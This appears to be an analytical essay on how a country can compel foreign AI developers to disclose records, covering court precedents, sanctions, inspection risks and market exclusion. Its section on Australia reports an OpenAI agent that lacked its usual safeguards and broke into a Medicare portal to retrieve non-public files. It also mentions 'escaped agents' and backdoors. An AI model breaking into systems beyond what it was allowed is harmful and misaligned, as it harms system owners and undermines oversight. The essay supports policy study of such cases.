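American courts have dealt with blocking statutes for decades. The leading case began in 1980, when a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa. The injured sued its makers, two companies owned by the French state, and requested documents. The companies replied that French law forbade them to comply and that the plaintiffs should use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts in one country request evidence from another.

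In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional. It also held that a blocking statute does not remove an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence, even if the party would break foreign law by obeying. The lower court had to weigh the interests on both sides, and the Supreme Court listed five relevant factors. If the invented developer were before such a court in C, the factors would apply to its job log in this way:

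| Factor | The job log in B |
|---|---|
| How important the evidence is to the case | Very, because it could settle whether the run lasted 23 or 29 days |
| How specific the request is | Specific, if C asks for one month's log for one customer |
| Whether the information originated in the court's country | It did not, which favours the developer |
| Whether the evidence is available another way | Probably not |
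| Whose important interests would suffer | C's interest in safety against B's in secrecy |

A narrow request would have a good chance under this test, much better than a demand for every record in the data centre. Four justices would have given the treaty procedure more protection by having courts use it first in most cases, partly because they doubted that judges could weigh a foreign country's interests fairly. Since that ruling, American courts have usually ordered parties to produce the evidence.

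American courts have reached similar results under China's newer laws. In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022), a federal court in California ordered a Chinese company to bring computers to the United States for inspection. The company argued that China's Personal Information Protection Law required consent from employees whose data was on the computers. The court held that its order fell under Article 13, which allows processing without consent when it is necessary to fulfil a legal duty. Another court followed this reasoning in 2023. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* argues that both courts misread the law, because Article 13 removes only the need for consent. The need for official approval comes from Article 41, which has no such exception. On this reading, the company could be punished in China for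 obeying the American order.

A court can put increasing pressure on a party that refuses to produce evidence by imposing daily fines, drawing an adverse inference, barring the party from using other evidence on the point or, in the end, deciding the case against it. It can also consider whether the party acted in good faith. In 1958 the US Supreme Court held that a judge should not have dismissed the case of a Swiss company that had made real efforts to produce bank records but was prevented by Swiss secrecy law. The Court added that the judge might still draw inferences against the company on particular facts. C could similarly ask whether the developer had applied for B's approval and which records it had handed over in the meantime.

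All these sanctions depend on the court's power over the party. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to supply records for an investigation into payments for North Korea. Each faced a fine of $50,000 a day. Two had American branches. The third did not, but it held an account with an American bank, and US law allowed the government to have that account closed. A developer that has no office in C but needs C's market is in the same position as the third bank.

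A regulator may be unable to collect a fine from a developer in another country. A product-approval office also cannot use the Hague Convention, which is for courts in civil and commercial cases. If the regulator's only sanction is to ban the model, it must either do so or accept the refusal. A developer may reasonably expect it to hesitate to ban a model over a small gap in a log.

As a milder alternative to banning the model, C could presume that the training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP until the developer proved otherwise. The developer could then keep its log private and accept the duties that apply above the threshold. In the earlier example, this would cost it €20 million, the amount it hoped to save with a false declaration. An honest developer under a blocking statute would also have to pay, but it could still sell its model, and C would not have to accuse it of lying.

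### What the host has to lose

B may have a good reason to refuse even when the declaration is true. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information about other technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

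Some of these risks would arise in any inspection. People who enter a data centre to count chips could also learn about its security systems and the weaknesses of its hardware. Anyone testing whether a model could attack a power grid might need to know where that grid is vulnerable. Testing whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons involves knowledge that governments keep secret from their own citizens. If C's testers discovered a dangerous ability that the developer had missed, C's army might learn of it before A did. A leak of the model's weights would be worse, since no one could recall the copies.

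Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. For instance, methods for confirming how much compute a run used probably do nothing to make models more capable. C can run many safety tests without B's help but cannot check the compute-use declaration from outside. However, B may have less to fear from a narrow check of compute than from a joint test for dangerous abilities, so it may be more willing to help with the check that C cannot do alone.

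The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but limited what the aircraft could observe. They could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. B could similarly let C measure the number of chips and their hours of use on equipment that both sides had examined, without letting C see what the chips computed. The rival might still hide a flaw in the equipment that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also propose common security standards for model weights that an outsider could check without handling the weights.

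C can learn more from a refusal if it has first offered a narrow check that B's law permits. Suppose C begins with even odds that the declaration is true. A refusal that B's law requires would not change those odds. But perhaps 20 percent of honest developers would refuse the narrow check, compared with 70 percent of dishonest ones. A refusal would then lower the chance that the declaration is true from 50 to about 22 percent.

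### Australia and the OpenAI agent

In 2026 Australia had to investigate an AI model it could not test, run by a company whose records were in the United States. The dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of its past tests and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an inbox for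 security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute first heard about the incident on 19 September.

OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said the company had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Services Australia could check part of this account against its own server logs, and did so. It could also close the portal. But it had no way to learn about the incident without OpenAI. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email.

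Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. The company was using its own models and about 7,000 chips to search some 50 petabytes of data for incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day. Australia could look for break-ins on its own servers, but it could not repeat that search or order OpenAI to let someone else do so. It also could not force OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that he declined and sent Kwon.

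A criminal investigation might have allowed Australia to request records through its legal-assistance treaty with the United States. But the federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) quotes the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, telling parliament that the agency was learning about escaped agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". The agency had access to the most advanced models, but only over a connection to the United States.

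The government's own review ended in November, and on the 10th ministers accepted all 18 of its recommendations but did not publish the full report. They announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a law they intend to introduce in 2027. Companies would have to let independent evaluators test their models, report incidents to the government quickly, and maintain security throughout development. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the announcement included no draft law, starting date or threshold for which companies it would cover. The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. In the wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post, the government should "consider" mandatory reporting, and departments should explore a new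 offence of failing to prevent harm by a model.

A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay but not removed it. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. If the law had required notice as soon as the company recorded the incident, Australia would have heard at least 29 days sooner. The rest of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything, so a duty to report could not have shortened it.

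The new duties would apply to frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia", according to the ministers' statement in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. OpenAI sells its products there, so it would have a reason to comply even for a model it had never released. A foreign developer with no Australian customers could cause the same kind of breach but would have no Australian sales to lose. Perhaps for this reason, officials also want companies to train models in Australia, where the government would have more "access and influence". As the host state, Australia would have powers of entry that it could not get by setting conditions on sales.

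### When the threat of exclusion should work

The developer will open its records if it expects to earn more from selling in C than it expects to lose from a leak. Suppose a leak of the weights would cost the developer €500 million, and it expects to earn €20 million in C. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that C will let the weights leak, the expected cost of access is €50 million, and the developer should leave. If C's testers work on the developer's own computers and the risk falls to 1 percent, the expected cost is €5 million, and the developer should stay. A small country can therefore strengthen its threat by asking for less access and better protecting what it receives.

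The weights of an open-weight model are already public, but its training records may still be secret. The developer may also earn little or nothing from downloads in country C. It therefore has less to hide than the developer of a closed model, but it also has less revenue to lose if it refuses access.

C must also be able to recognise a refusal. If the European Commission demands the weights of a closed model and does not receive them, everyone involved knows it. But a developer that hands over a log covering only 23 of 29 days appears to have cooperated fully. In Australia's case, there was no refusal to punish for 83 days because it had not asked OpenAI a question. If a model's weights are open, a refusal to hand them over doesn't matter because C can test the model anyway, but C can still miss a gap in the model's training records.

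Exclusion works best on closed models that people use through the developer's servers. The developer can turn away customers in C, and C can order app stores and payment companies to help. Some users will get around the block, but hospitals, banks and government offices mostly will not. If a model is open-weight, C can restrict only the businesses that use it, which mainly hurts companies in C.

The dispute over Chinese auditors met all these conditions, yet access came only after Congress had set a deadline for delisting.

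### Models that stayed out

Several AI companies have lost access to a market, or stayed out of it, because of its rules. Most of these disputes have been about personal data.

Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world that May. Ireland's data protection regulator said in June that Google had not given it a detailed briefing, and Bard arrived in July after Google answered questions and made changes. Both companies wanted these customers and could meet the regulators' demands with little effort and without revealing important secrets.

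DeepSeek responded differently to regulators in Italy and South Korea in 2025. When Italy's regulator asked what personal data it collected, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator called the answer completely insufficient and ordered a block, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted shortcomings, appointed a local representative and suspended downloads in February. The Korean regulator found that the app had been sending users' prompts to another company in China without their consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and downloads resumed in April. Korea's pressure produced information and better conduct, while Italy's at first only got the app blocked. People in both countries could still download the model's weights.

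In July 2024 Meta chose not to release its upcoming open-weight multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU, saying that European regulation was too unpredictable. Under the licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, people living in the EU and companies based there had no rights to its multimodal models, though Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere had built on them. The restriction mostly affected European developers who respected the licence, since anyone willing to ignore it could find copies of the models online.
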